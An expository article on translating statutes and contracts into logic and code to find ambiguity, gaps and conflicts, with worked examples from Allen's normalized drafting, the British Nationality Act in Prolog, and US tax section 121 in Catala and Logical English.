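# Translating statutes and contracts into code to find hidden ambiguity

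## How writing a text as code exposes ambiguity

Since the 1950s, lawyers and computer scientists have rewritten statutes and contracts as logical formulas and, later, as computer programs. A formalization is a version of a text in a language with exact rules of meaning, and the encoder is the person or AI model that produces it. Most formalizations have a practical purpose, such as calculating a tax or telling people whether they qualify for a benefit. Rules as code is the practice of publishing, and sometimes drafting, legal rules together with a version that computers can run.

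Writing a statute or contract as code exposes ambiguity because a program must produce a definite result for each case, and the encoder keeps finding cases that the drafter never settled. Some of these are trivial, but others determine who gets paid. In principle, the technique should work on any text that tells someone what to do, including the plans that AI systems now write in ordinary language.

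### One sentence, two programs

Take an invented rule:

> A person over 65 who is disabled or lives alone and has no car shall receive the supplement.

It looks clear enough until someone asks whether a disabled person may own a car. On a generous reading, disability is enough, and only people who qualify by living alone must also be without a car. On a strict reading, nobody with a car gets the supplement. English prose has no brackets to show which words belong together. Formulas do:

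```
generous:  over_65 AND (disabled OR (lives_alone AND no_car))
strict:    over_65 AND ((disabled OR lives_alone) AND no_car)
```

For a person over 65, three yes-or-no facts remain, which makes eight combinations.

| Disabled | Lives alone | Has a car | Generous formula | Strict formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | true | true |
| yes | yes | yes | **true** | **false** |
| yes | no | no | true | true |
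| yes | no | yes | **true** | **false** |
| no | yes | no | true | true |
| no | yes | yes | false | false |
| no | no | no | false | false |
| no | no | yes | false | false |

The formulas agree in six rows and differ in the two where the person is disabled and has a car. A disabled 70-year-old car owner is therefore a distinguishing case, meaning a concrete set of facts on which two readings give different results. In the table, everyone who qualifies under the strict reading also qualifies under the generous one, so an official would only have to count disabled car owners over 65 to work out the difference in cost.

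For the purposes of encoding, a text is ambiguous when it has two or more readings that give different results in some case. If disabled people could not own cars, the two formulas would still look different on paper, but the difference would not matter because they would always give the same result.

Real bills contain the same fault. Allen and Engholm (1980), in *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting*, analyzed a 1977 US health bill that covered outpatient psychiatric care from a group practice, a hospital, a community mental health center or another mental health clinic "which furnishes comprehensive mental health services". Those closing words may apply only to the clinics, to the clinics and the centers, or to all four kinds of provider. Allen and Engholm wrote out the three readings by changing only the indentation. A hospital without comprehensive mental health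 services qualifies under the first two readings but not the third. According to Allen and Engholm, services worth billions of dollars depended on which reading applied.

### Other ways for a text to fall short

Structural ambiguity is doubt about how words group together. Word-sense ambiguity comes from a single word with several meanings. For example, "has no car" may mean that a person owns no car or that she has none to use. The difference matters to a woman who owns no car but drives her son's.

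Connecting words such as "or" can also be ambiguous. Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, distinguished an inclusive "or", which is true when either part or both parts hold, from an exclusive "or", which is false when both hold. The supplement rule needs the inclusive "or", because the exclusive one would deny the supplement to people who are both disabled and alone. In "a pensioner may claim a bus pass or a taxi allowance", the drafter probably meant the exclusive "or". Lawmakers sometimes write "and/or" to be safe, but *Law Smells* (2021), a catalogue of drafting faults modeled on those programmers look for in software, describes it as mathematically redundant.

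Boundaries are easy to overlook. "Over 65" may begin the day after a 65th birthday or only at 66. Suppose a schedule sets one rate for monthly incomes of "0 to 200" and another for "200 to 400". An income of exactly 200 falls in both bands. This is a conflict, a case for which the text gives two incompatible results. Changing the first band to "0 to 199" replaces the conflict with a gap, a case for which the text gives no result, because an income of 199.50 falls in neither band.

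Sometimes a text lists calculations without giving their order. If an office must reduce a supplement of 500 euros "by 10 percent and by 50 euros", the claimant receives 400 euros if the percentage comes off first and 405 if it comes off last. Electoral laws that turn votes into seats through several rounds of arithmetic can have the same problem, with greater consequences.

Some apparent conflicts are exceptions rather than defects. If a later section said that no resident of a care home shall receive the supplement, a lawyer would treat it as an exception to the earlier rule. Statutes are routinely written this way. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, describes how later paragraphs revise earlier definitions. Default logic, in which a general rule holds unless a stated exception applies, fits this style of drafting better than ordinary logic does.

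Vagueness differs from ambiguity in that a vague term has a clear enough sense but no sharp boundary. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) gives the example of a man 1.8 meters tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and further investigation won't settle it. "Disabled" is vague in the same way. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how even a carefully drafted general term in a legal rule will meet cases that it neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. An encoder can list the readings of an ambiguous sentence and choose one. A vague word has no such list of readings, so the encoder must either leave the judgment to a person or set a threshold, which changes the rule.

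Drafters often choose vague words like "reasonable" so that courts can deal with facts that nobody foresaw. Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, observe that uncertainty about structure is often accidental and uncertainty about meaning is often deliberate, though they caution against treating this as a neat division. Allen and Engholm accepted that a legislature might leave questions of structure open too. They objected to loose drafting because it can leave a question to an agency or a court by accident, when the legislature should decide knowingly whether to do so.

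### How coding brings the problem out

Encoding exposes these defects in three ways. First, the encoder must pick a single structure, because no formula means both the generous and the strict rule. Someone who stops to place the brackets will probably notice the ambiguity. But an encoder can miss it, because most programming languages group "and" before "or", much as multiplication comes before addition. An encoder who tests for age on one line and types the other three conditions on the next, in the order of the English sentence, gets the generous reading without thinking about how they group. Berry and colleagues warn against assuming such precedence rules in ordinary prose.

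The program must also return a result for every input. According to Suffolk LIT Lab's *Representing Law as Code*, lawyers learn to apply law to facts, while turning a rule into code means applying it to all possible sets of facts at once. A caseworker may go years without meeting a disabled applicant who owns a car, but the program has to handle her from the first day, along with a healthy 40-year-old. The supplement rule states who shall receive the money, but not whether everybody else is refused. Allen described this as the difference between "if" and "if and only if". He noted that courts sometimes hold that other facts could lead to the same legal result, and sometimes that the legislature excluded other facts by naming one condition. So the rule either refuses the 40-year-old or leaves a gap that another provision might fill. Together with the doubts about grouping, "over 65" and "has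 no car", this makes four independent two-way choices, so the rule's eighteen words allow sixteen different programs.

Finally, two people can encode the same text separately and compare their programs' results. If the programs disagree about an applicant, they can ask a lawyer about that case, which is much easier than asking whether a paragraph is clear. Berry and colleagues list formalization among the ways to detect ambiguity, but they say that perhaps the most effective ways are comparing different readers' interpretations and reading an interpretation back to the author. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, also favor comparison, but say it is practical only for small sets of requirements. That was true when every extra interpretation took up a person's time, but language models can now produce additional formalizations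 with little human work.

Concrete cases reveal errors that careful prose misses, and the handbook by Berry and colleagues seems to include an example by accident. It discusses a requirement that an aircraft shall raise an alert if it is non-friendly and has an unknown mission or could enter restricted airspace within five minutes. To clarify the grouping, the handbook comments that a non-friendly aircraft is acceptable as long as its mission is known or it is more than five minutes away. Taken literally, this makes a non-friendly aircraft on a known mission acceptable even when it is three minutes away. But both groupings of the requirement call for an alert in that case, and so does one of the handbook's own test cases.

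With three yes-or-no facts, anyone can find a distinguishing case by filling in a table. With thirty, the table has more than a billion rows, so it helps to use a solver, a program that finds values making a logical formula true or proves that there are none. SAT solvers handle variables that are either true or false, while SMT solvers also handle numbers and other kinds of data, such as incomes and dates. To compare the two supplement rules, the encoder asks the solver for values that make one formula true and the other false. The solver returns something like "over 65, disabled, has a car". It does not try every row, because each contradiction it finds lets it rule out a large block of combinations at once. If it proves that no such values exist, the two formulas agree in every case. For hard formulas, it may run out of time before it reaches either result. The encoder also has to add obvious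 facts by hand, such as how age relates to date of birth, or the solver may return a person who is over 65 and was born last year. The solver compares only the formulas, so if both encoders chose the generous reading, it will find no difference even though the original sentence is still ambiguous.

### Ambiguity, bug or mistake

When two programs that encode the same text disagree, the text may be ambiguous or one of the programs may be wrong. Suppose a welfare office's existing software rejects a disabled 70-year-old who has a car. The office may be using the strict reading, in which case the disagreement reveals an ambiguity in the text. If the software rejects a disabled 70-year-old without a car, it has a bug, because she qualifies under every reading. If the new code rejects her instead, the encoder has made a mistake. People who report that they "found errors in the law" by coding it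 do not always distinguish between these cases.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, describe both software bugs and encoders' mistakes. They report that Colorado's benefits system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in no legal text or official guidance on the program. They also had fifteen teams turn a passage of the US Bankruptcy Code into an advice tool. The passage lists kinds of debt that bankruptcy does not cancel, and courts agree that each debt must be considered separately. Thirteen of the fifteen tools got this undisputed structure wrong. Some teams concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. Having a law student on the team hardly helped: five of the six teams with one failed, as did eight of the nine without. Comparing these tools would have turned up many disagreements,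 but most of the structural ones would have come from encoders' mistakes rather than ambiguity in the statute. Telling the two apart requires going back to the text, and often to the case law.

The main worry about translating a text into code is that the encoder can resolve an ambiguity without noticing it. Kamsties and colleagues describe how an ambiguous requirement turns into an "unambiguously wrong" formal one, which goes unnoticed because the experts who could spot the error often cannot read the formal language well enough. Their example is an instruction to shut off pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level in the tank varied continuously, so the phrase could refer to the mean level over those seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers took it to mean the minimum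 without realizing they had made a choice. With large, fast waves, the water could then rise dangerously high without triggering the shutoff, because each trough brought the minimum back below 100 meters.

Brackets would not have helped those engineers, because they needed to know about the waves. Kamsties and colleagues report that reviewers of one requirements document found 4 ambiguities that any attentive reader could see and 54 that depended on knowledge of the project. This is a single software document, and the ratio for statutes may be quite different, but it suggests that the ambiguities that are easiest to write as formulas may be a small share of the total.

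People who translate a text into code make a silent choice when they pick one reading without recording that the text allowed others, and they sometimes do so knowingly. The bankruptcy passage lets a debtor escape a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", a vague phrase for which US courts use two competing tests. Escher and colleagues found that none of the nine teams without a law student recognized that the phrase was open to interpretation. One of those teams left it out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. The law students all saw the difficulty, but many of them knowingly narrowed the law by replacing one test's "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a computer can check an income against a number. Judges have canceled loans for people well above that line. An official who later inherited the program would see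 a poverty threshold and have no reason to suspect that a judge might be more lenient, unless someone had explained the choice in a code comment.

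## Symbolic logic and the British Nationality Act

### Allen's pulverized statutes

In 1957 Allen, then a research fellow at Yale Law School, proposed that lawyers write statutes and wills in a notation halfway between prose and logic. The technique, which he called "systematic pulverization", needed no computer. The drafter broke a provision into its smallest complete statements and marked every connection between them as "and", "not", "if", "if and only if", or one of the two kinds of "or". A drafter could still leave an "or" ambiguous, but only deliberately, by keeping the ordinary lower-case word.

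In 1944 the House of Lords held a bequest invalid because of the word "or". The testator had left money to such "charitable or benevolent" objects as his executors might select. English law allowed executors to choose among charities but not among recipients in general, and most of the Lords thought that "or" let in gifts that were benevolent but not charitable. If the will had said "and", the charities would have received the money. One of the appeal judges had remarked that it would go instead to first cousins once removed, whom the testator probably did not know existed.

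Allen worked through a longer example from the Uniform Sales Act, a model American law. Section 65 lets a seller cancel a sale when three conditions hold: the goods are undelivered, the buyer has defaulted in one of several listed ways, and the seller gives notice. If all three hold, the seller may certainly cancel. But the section does not make clear what happens when one is missing. Each condition may be indispensable, or it may be part of one route to cancellation among others. That makes two options for each of three conditions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Here are three of them:

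```
IF undelivered AND default AND notice THEN may_cancel

IF undelivered AND default
THEN (may_cancel IF AND ONLY IF notice)

may_cancel IF AND ONLY IF (undelivered AND default AND notice)
```

The formulas differ for a seller who still has the goods and whose buyer has defaulted, but who has given no notice. The first gives no result, so another provision might still let her cancel. Under the other two, she cannot cancel. Of all eight readings, four bar cancellation and four leave the question open. Two more test cases, one where the only unmet condition is default and one where it is non-delivery, are enough to tell all eight readings apart.

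Allen chose between them by ordinary legal reading, because symbolic logic had let him list the candidates but not rank them. Another section of the same act gives sellers a different route to cancellation, so he concluded that notice was probably not required and preferred the first formula. Eight is only an approximate count of the section's reasonable readings. It leaves out readings that Allen had already excluded by deciding from context how to take the "or" between the kinds of default, and it may still be too high, since some of the eight are combinations that nobody would ever argue for. He thought the full list would still be useful to an advocate looking for arguments.

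Pulverization could also reveal omissions. In 1956 the criminal law scholar Jerome Hall proposed replacing the M'Naghten rule, the English insanity test of 1843. Under Hall's draft, a person commits no crime if mental disease leaves him unable to understand what he is doing and to control his conduct. To decide this, the court must find whether the defendant could understand the physical nature of his conduct and whether he could realize that it was morally wrong. When Allen broke the draft into parts, he found nothing that connected these findings to the test. If a defendant understood what he was doing but could not realize that it was wrong, the draft gave no result. Allen added the link he thought Hall probably intended, that either incapacity is enough, but admitted that Hall might have meant something else.

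The same notation could check a rewrite. In the US tax code of 1954, section 74 counted prizes as income, with an exception for some awards that recognize achievement, and section 117 dealt with scholarships. Allen combined the relevant parts into a single rule about prizes:

```
a prize is not income IF AND ONLY IF
    section 117 excludes it
    OR (it recognizes an achievement
        AND the winner did nothing to enter
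        AND the winner owes no substantial future services)
```

There are five yes-or-no facts here, including whether the money is a prize at all, so a complete table has 32 rows. In 16 of them the money is not a prize, and neither version gives a result. In the other 16, the two versions agree in every row, counting the prize as income in seven and excluding it in nine. This proves that the two are equivalent and is much easier to follow than the symbolic proof, which Allen put at about 100 steps. However, he filled in the column for the original code from his own reading of it, so if he had misunderstood section 117, both columns would contain the same mistake and still match.

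### Normalized drafting

By the 1970s pulverization had become "normalized" drafting, which puts each rule into a standard if-then layout with numbered conditions and leaves vague words unchanged. Allen and Engholm (1978), in *Normalized Legal Drafting and the Query Method*, argued for it using a Louisiana case. The state had banned obscene language in anonymous telephone calls, and the legislature later added the words "and threats of any kind whatsoever". A man named Hill made an obscene call without any specific threat. The trial court dismissed the charge because it thought the crime now required both obscenity and threats. In 1963 the Louisiana Supreme Court read "and" as "or" and sided with the prosecution.

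Allen and Engholm pointed out that the court could have left the word "and" unchanged. "No person shall use obscene language and threats" may be short for two bans, one on obscene language and one on threats, or it may be a single ban on using them together. The two readings give different results for Hill's call. The legislature had presumably meant to widen the offense, but under the second reading it had narrowed the offense.

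They also normalized section 354 of the tax code, which exempts certain exchanges of stock and securities from tax when companies reorganize. The section consists of a general rule, a limitation, an exception and a special provision for railroads. To draw it as one if-then statement, they had to decide how the railroad provision connected to the other parts. The provision for approved railroad plans might override only the exception, or it might also override the limitation, which denies the exemption to an investor who receives securities with a larger principal than those she gave up. The two readings give different results for a railroad bondholder whose new bond has a larger principal than her old one. Tax regulations had already settled the point in her favor. The statute was ambiguous on this point but the law as a whole was not, so someone who encoded only the statute would have overstated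 the problem.

Over nine years of experiments at the University of Michigan, law students answered questions roughly 20 percent faster and 30 percent more accurately with normalized tax provisions than with the originals. Allen ran these experiments himself. The questions depended only on structure, so the results are evidence about readability, not about whether the normalized text states the law correctly. Some legislators were persuaded, and Gray's *How Expert Systems in Legislative Drafting Might Influence the Law* reports on normalized statutes that Tennessee enacted.

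A legislature can enact the normalized text of a new law, but Allen and Engholm conceded that any rewording of an existing law is an interpretation.

### A nationality law in Prolog

The British Nationality Act 1981 was already on the books when a group at Imperial College London translated most of it into a program. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, used Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules, and each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. The act's first clause makes a child born in the United Kingdom a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the mother or father is a citizen or is "settled" in the country, a term that the act defines later. The clause applies to births from January 1, 1983. In simplified form, the Prolog looks like this:

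```
citizen_by_birth(Child, Day) :-
    born_in_uk(Child),
    born_on(Child, Day),
    on_or_after_1_jan_1983(Day),
    parent(Adult, Child),
    qualifies(Adult, Day).

qualifies(Adult, Day) :- citizen(Adult, Day).
qualifies(Adult, Day) :- settled_in_uk(Adult, Day).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Words that start with a capital letter are variables, which can stand for any person or date. `qualifies` has two rules, and satisfying either is enough, so the pair expresses "or".

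Prolog works backwards from a question. In the group's sample session, the user asks whether Peter was a citizen on January 16, 1984. The system finds a rule that would make him a citizen and tries to establish its conditions one by one. Where it has neither a fact nor a rule, it prompts the user, who enters that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on May 3, 1983 and that William is his father. It must then establish William's status the same way. At the end it can display each rule it used, so a user who doubts the result can compare those rules with the act.

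The first version of the rule was too simple. A later subsection applies only to people who did not become citizens under the earlier ones, so the program had to record when each person became a citizen and under which subsection. "Parent" also needed a date, because under the act a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. These were the encoder's mistakes rather than faults in the act, which settled each point a few pages later.

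Sergot and colleagues give one example of imprecision in the text itself: the act does not state when a person becomes a citizen. For an ordinary birth they assumed the day of birth, which is uncontroversial. Abandoned babies were harder because their date of birth may be unknown. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown", so strictly the baby's citizenship should also date from birth. The group instead used the day of discovery, explained the choice and noted that it would be easy to change.

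The words "unless the contrary is shown" caused more trouble, because of how Prolog handles "not". It treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q fails, a convention known as negation as failure. This suits general rules with exceptions, much as default logic does. But suppose an encoder writes that an abandoned baby is a citizen if it is not the case that she was not born to a qualifying parent, and uses Prolog's "not" both times. For a baby whose parents are unknown:

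1. The program tries to prove that she has a qualifying parent, and fails.
2. It therefore concludes that she was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. That counts as showing the contrary, so it refuses her citizenship.

This is the opposite of the act's purpose, and it would happen to the very babies the provision is meant to protect. The group solved the problem by treating the contrary as shown only when both parents are known and neither qualifies. Here too the danger came from the translation, because no sensible reader would think the act excludes foundlings because their parents are unknown.

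While working on this rule, Sergot and colleagues found a case that the drafters seem not to have foreseen. Suppose a foundling's parents are later identified, and neither was a citizen or settled when she was born. The program would withdraw its earlier conclusion, but the group found no provision for this in the act. Perhaps she was never a citizen, or perhaps she stops being one on the day her parents are identified, or perhaps she keeps her citizenship because nobody had shown the contrary when she was found. If she had a baby in Britain before her parents appeared, the baby's citizenship could depend on the answer.

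The group handled vague terms more simply. The act does not define "good character" or "sufficient knowledge of English", and the group did not try to. Instead, the program could give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, calls this bracketing the vague concepts. This approach avoids an unstated choice like the law students' poverty line, but it leaves the hardest question, whether the term applies, to the user.

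Another provision covers people who would have become citizens but for having died or renounced their citizenship. To encode it, the group had to decide which of the other conditions a dead person must have met, and then write a separate set of rules. Sergot and colleagues thought the main difficulty with such phrases was working out what the drafter had intended, rather than representing it in logic.

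Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The complete program had about 500 rules. The group found less imprecision than they had expected, and where the text was imprecise or ambiguous, they could usually identify the intended meaning with little difficulty.

### Leith's objection and the reply

Philip Leith, who had moved from computer science to a law school, accused the Imperial College group of a "muddled view of the legal process" in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986). Leith (2010) repeats the charge in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, though he concedes that his original tone could have been more measured. He argues that legislation must be interpreted in a social context, and that turning it into formal rules removes that context. If so, people make the important decisions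 before the logic is applied. The program can record how Sadri understood the act, but running it won't show that a judge would understand it differently.

Leith also objects to the logic itself, citing philosophers who think the logical symbol for "if ... then" does not mean what the English words mean. This objection is weaker because, for a rule that grants citizenship when certain conditions hold, the mismatch matters mostly when the conditions do not hold. Allen had shown in 1957 how to mark that distinction.

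Sergot and colleagues chose the act partly because it was new and had no case law. In their 1986 paper, they stress that they were applying rules mechanically to individual cases, not simulating legal reasoning. They compare encoding a statute to choosing axioms in mathematics. A mathematician can derive theorems rigorously from axioms but has no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms. Similarly, the encoder must work by trial and error.

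*The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990) gave a fuller reply from the logic programming side. It recommends programs with one fixed interpretation for routine administration, but favors systems that hold several interpretations, even conflicting ones, for dealing with ambiguity, testing proposed laws or advising citizens. Allen and Saxon (1991), in *More IA needed in AI*, likewise complained that existing legal expert systems contained only one of many possible structural interpretations, and they built a prototype to help users deal with the others. This approach answers Leith's objection largely by accepting that a program with a single reading is poorly suited to finding ambiguity, however well it applies that reading.

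Leith is right about the finished program, but his objection is weaker against what people notice while writing one. Without knowing any logic, anyone can check Hall's draft for the missing link, or look in the Nationality Act for a provision about foundlings whose parents turn up. The group had no lawyer to consult, and a lawyer might reply that some general principle of nationality law covers the foundling. Such a principle would fill the gap from outside the act, much as the tax regulations did for the railroad bondholder. Allen's lists of readings also hold up against the objection, as long as nobody mistakes the number of possible structures for the number of plausible ones.

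The claim that the act contained little ambiguity does not hold up, because one student did the translating and the group itself judged which meanings were intended. Readers may each find a sentence clear and still understand it differently, which is why later experiments gave the same law to several encoders. The tools descended from this work, including Catala and the controlled English in which *LE for LA* restates the act's first clause, make it easier for a lawyer to check an encoder's reading, but they do not supply a second reading. In *A-Hohfeld*, Allen and Saxon (1993) later looked for alternative readings of Imperial College's own library regulations of 1982, and articulated 2,560 structural interpretations of the four sentences they contained.

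## Section 121 and French family benefits in Catala

Fariba Sadri translated most of the British Nationality Act without a lawyer. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed Catala, a programming language for tax and benefits law, so that a lawyer could sit beside the programmer and follow the code. For their 2021 paper, *Catala*, they interviewed lawyers and programmers at a large French administration. Officially, the lawyers turned statutes into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and the programmers turned that into code, often without looking at the statute again. In practice, the specification was often ambiguous too, and the programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant. A reading settled over the phone can easily end up in the code with no sign that anyone had to choose it.

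### Law and code on the same page

A Catala file contains the full text of the law, with each paragraph followed directly by its code. The paper's main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit when people sell their home. Subsection (a) by itself exempts the whole profit if the taxpayer owned and used the property as a principal residence for periods "aggregating 2 years or more" during the five years before the sale. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000, and paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples who file a joint return.

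Before coding any rule, the encoder declares the facts and amounts it depends on, such as the periods of ownership, the periods of use and the gain. Catala organizes these into scopes. A scope is a self-contained calculation that other parts of the program can run with different facts. One scope covers a single person, and another covers the tax return and runs the first scope for each spouse. With shortened names, the ownership test for one person looks like this:

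```
scope OnePerson:
  rule ownership_test under condition
    total_days of periods_owned >= 730 day
  consequence fulfilled
```

The Catala code uses 730 days for the statute's two years. Two calendar years contain 731 days if they include a February 29, so someone who sells one day short of two such years meets the requirement if it is measured in days but not if it is measured in calendar years. A tax regulation resolves this by defining a year as 365 days for section 121. The 2021 version of Catala couldn't express a length of time in years, so the encoder had to decide how many days to use.

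Boundaries still cause mistakes. Merigoux's (2022) slides, *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, build up the same test in informal code that requires more than two years. Taken literally, that code would reject a seller who had owned and used the house for exactly two years, even though the seller qualifies under the statute. The Catala version later in the slides has the correct boundary.

Scopes become useful when a couple fails the joint-return test for the $500,000 cap. Paragraph (b)(2)(B) then gives them the sum of the caps each would have if unmarried. Suppose a wife has owned and lived in a house for six years and her husband moved in a year ago. They fail the test because both spouses must have lived there for two years. The program then runs the single-person scope twice, which gives $250,000 for her and nothing for him. If they sell at a gain of $300,000, they owe tax on $50,000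 of it. If he had moved in two years earlier, they could have used the $500,000 cap and owed nothing.

Under paragraph (b)(4), a surviving spouse who has not remarried keeps the $500,000 cap if they sell within two years of the death and the couple met the joint-return test immediately before it. The program therefore has to run that test as of a date earlier than the sale. This makes the date an input to the test, although nothing in the test's own wording suggests that the date will vary.

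### One definition, none or two

Catala handles the caps with default logic. The encoder can write the general rule beside paragraph (b)(1) and the exception beside paragraph (b)(2)(A), in the order of the statute:

```
scope TaxReturn:
  definition cap equals $250,000

  exception definition cap
    under condition joint_return_test
    consequence equals $500,000
```

The compiler, which turns Catala into an ordinary programming language, first gathers these scattered definitions into one expression:

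```
cap = ⟨ ⟨ joint_return_test :- $500,000 ⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩
```

The exceptions stand to the left of the bar and the general rule to the right. The symbol `:-` separates a condition from the value that follows if it holds, so the condition comes first here, unlike in Prolog. The general rule's condition is simply "true". To find the cap, the program works through these steps:

1. It evaluates every exception. If exactly one of them gives a value, that value is the result, and the general rule does not matter.
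2. If two or more exceptions give a value, it stops and reports a conflict.
3. If no exception gives a value, it uses the general rule, provided that the general rule's condition holds.
4. If that condition fails too, the expression is empty. An empty exception just means that the exception does not apply. If the whole definition of the cap is empty, there is a gap, and the program stops.

Changing one line of the code produces each kind of failure.

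| Code for the cap | Single seller | Couple who pass the joint-return test |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules, with the second marked `exception` | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Both rules, with the word `exception` left out | $250,000 | conflict |
| Only the $500,000 rule | gap | $500,000 |

In the middle row, two caps apply to the couple and the program cannot rank them. Merigoux and colleagues treat such a conflict as a sign of either a programming error or a serious flaw in the law. This one is a programming error, because paragraph (b)(2)(A) expressly substitutes $500,000 for $250,000.

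The surviving-spouse rule makes the same substitution, so leaving out `exception` there would also give a qualifying widow two caps and stop the program. But marking it as a second exception, alongside the joint-return rule, may not be enough. A widow can generally file a joint return with her late husband for the year of his death. If she sells the house later that year, she may meet the conditions of both exceptions. Both set the cap at $500,000, so the legal result is clear, but Catala reports a conflict whenever two exceptions of equal rank apply, even if they agree. The encoder would have to rank one above the other, although either order gives the same result.

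Catala can miss gaps in a statute. An amount of money has no value until a rule supplies one, but a yes-or-no condition counts as false unless a rule makes it true. If an encoder wrote the supplement for pensioners as a condition, the program would refuse the healthy 40-year-old without reporting a gap. This default is right for most benefit rules, but it treats "if" as "if and only if" before the encoder has considered Allen's question of which one is meant.

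### Searching for conflicts automatically

Even a real conflict stays hidden until someone runs the program on a household that triggers it. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that searches for such households. Its example is an imaginary income tax of 20 percent. Households that earn no more than $10,000 pay 10 percent instead, and households with three or more children pay 15 percent.

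The tool runs the program on one household, records which conditions held, and uses a solver to find another household that would change one of them. It might start with a childless household that earns $50,000 and pays 20 percent. Next it could try a household with the same income and three children, which pays 15 percent, and then a childless one that earns $8,000 and pays 10 percent. The remaining combination is a household with three children and an income of $8,000. Both exceptions apply to it, so the program reports a conflict. The household owes either $800 or $1,200, and the text doesn't specify which exception takes priority.

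This search can cover every path through the program because Catala code has no loops and no rules that call themselves. Goutagny and colleagues ran the tool on the largest real Catala program then available, an encoding of French housing benefits that is 19,655 lines long, including the legal text. The tool generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time.

A conflict, a gap or a division by zero is recognizable as an error even when the correct amount is unknown. In all other cases the program returns a plausible number, and someone who knows the law has to check whether it is right. Checking all 186,390 cases this way is impractical, although Goutagny and colleagues did adjust the tool to make its test cases easier for lawyers to understand. Someone encoding the law can also remove the tax conflict from the program by marking the low-income rule as an exception to the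 large-family rule. The tool then no longer reports the conflict, even though the text still does not say which rule takes priority.

### "Owned and used"

A phrase with two readings triggers no error at all in Catala, because the code contains only one of them. Robert Kowalski, who had worked on the Nationality Act program, and three colleagues found such a phrase when they rewrote part of section 121 in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run. Their paper, *Logical English for Law*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). The phrase is the condition in subsection (a) that the taxpayer has "owned and used" the property for periods adding up to two years. It could mean either of two things:

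- The periods in which the taxpayer owns and uses the property at the same time add up to at least two years.
- The periods of ownership add up to at least two years, and so do the periods of use, whether or not they overlap.

Kowalski and colleagues tested their program on a sale with $300,000 of "received income", which the program treats as the gain. In the five years before the sale, the taxpayer owned the house for two years and used it for three. Those facts are not enough to tell the readings apart, because two years and three years can fit into five with no overlap. Here are two life stories that match them:

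| Five years before the sale | Exempt if periods must coincide | Exempt if totals are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Lived elsewhere for two years, rented the house and lived in it for one, then bought it and stayed for two | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Rented the house and lived in it for three years, then bought it, moved out and let it to someone else for two | $0 | $250,000 |

The second seller is a distinguishing case because she owes tax on the full $300,000 if the periods must coincide, but on $50,000 if they need not. The Catala and Logical English versions both use the reading with separate totals.

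The regulation that fixes the year at 365 days also lets a taxpayer meet the two requirements at different times, so the second seller does get her exemption. A regulation similarly helped Allen and Engholm's railroad bondholder.

Kowalski and colleagues observe that the Catala team did not mention the ambiguity, but they were citing a later paper by the team. The original paper does note that the periods of ownership and use need not overlap. Merigoux and colleagues add that the code makes this explicit by keeping a separate list for each. But separate lists would fit either reading, since a program could also look for the days that appear on both. The lines that total each list separately implement the reading that no overlap is needed. A comment there citing the regulation would save the next programmer from working this out.

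The tax code also never states the common-sense idea that the $250,000 cap limits how much of a gain is exempt, as Kowalski and colleagues point out. Strictly, the paragraph requires only that the exempt amount "shall not exceed" $250,000, and an exemption of zero satisfies that. A very literal reader could therefore argue that someone with a gain of $300,000 loses the whole exemption. Neither team suggests this reading. Catala builds in the ordinary one, which exempts $250,000 and taxes the other $50,000.

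Translating Italian citizenship law into Logical English also exposed what looks like an oversight. A child born in Italy is a citizen if both parents are unknown or stateless, or if the child does not acquire "the citizenship of the parents" under the law of their country. Read literally, this leaves out a child with one stateless parent and one foreign parent who cannot pass on a citizenship. Kowalski and colleagues thought the legislature probably did not intend that, so they wrote a rule that looks at each parent separately and covers the child. But if a user enters that someone was born in Italy and enters no parents, the program grants citizenship because no parent fails the test. That result is right for a foundling, but the program also gives it when the user merely forgot to enter the parents.

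### How much lawyers can check

A team of programmers and specialist tax lawyers encoded section 121 as far as paragraph (b)(4) in four two-hour sessions. This covered about 15 percent of the section and produced around 350 lines, including the text of the law. At that pace the whole section would take just over 50 hours, although Merigoux and colleagues expected the rest to be easier because the most complicated exceptions come first. They thought a small team could encode the entire Internal Revenue Code in a few years. That is a large extrapolation from eight hours' work, though a lawyer on the team regarded section 121 as one of the hardest sections of the tax code.

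The Catala team used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the step that turns default logic into ordinary code. The proof gives good reason to trust that the compiled program handles exceptions as the Catala code specifies. No proof about the compiler can show whether the Catala code matches the law, so the project relies on lawyers to read the code and check.

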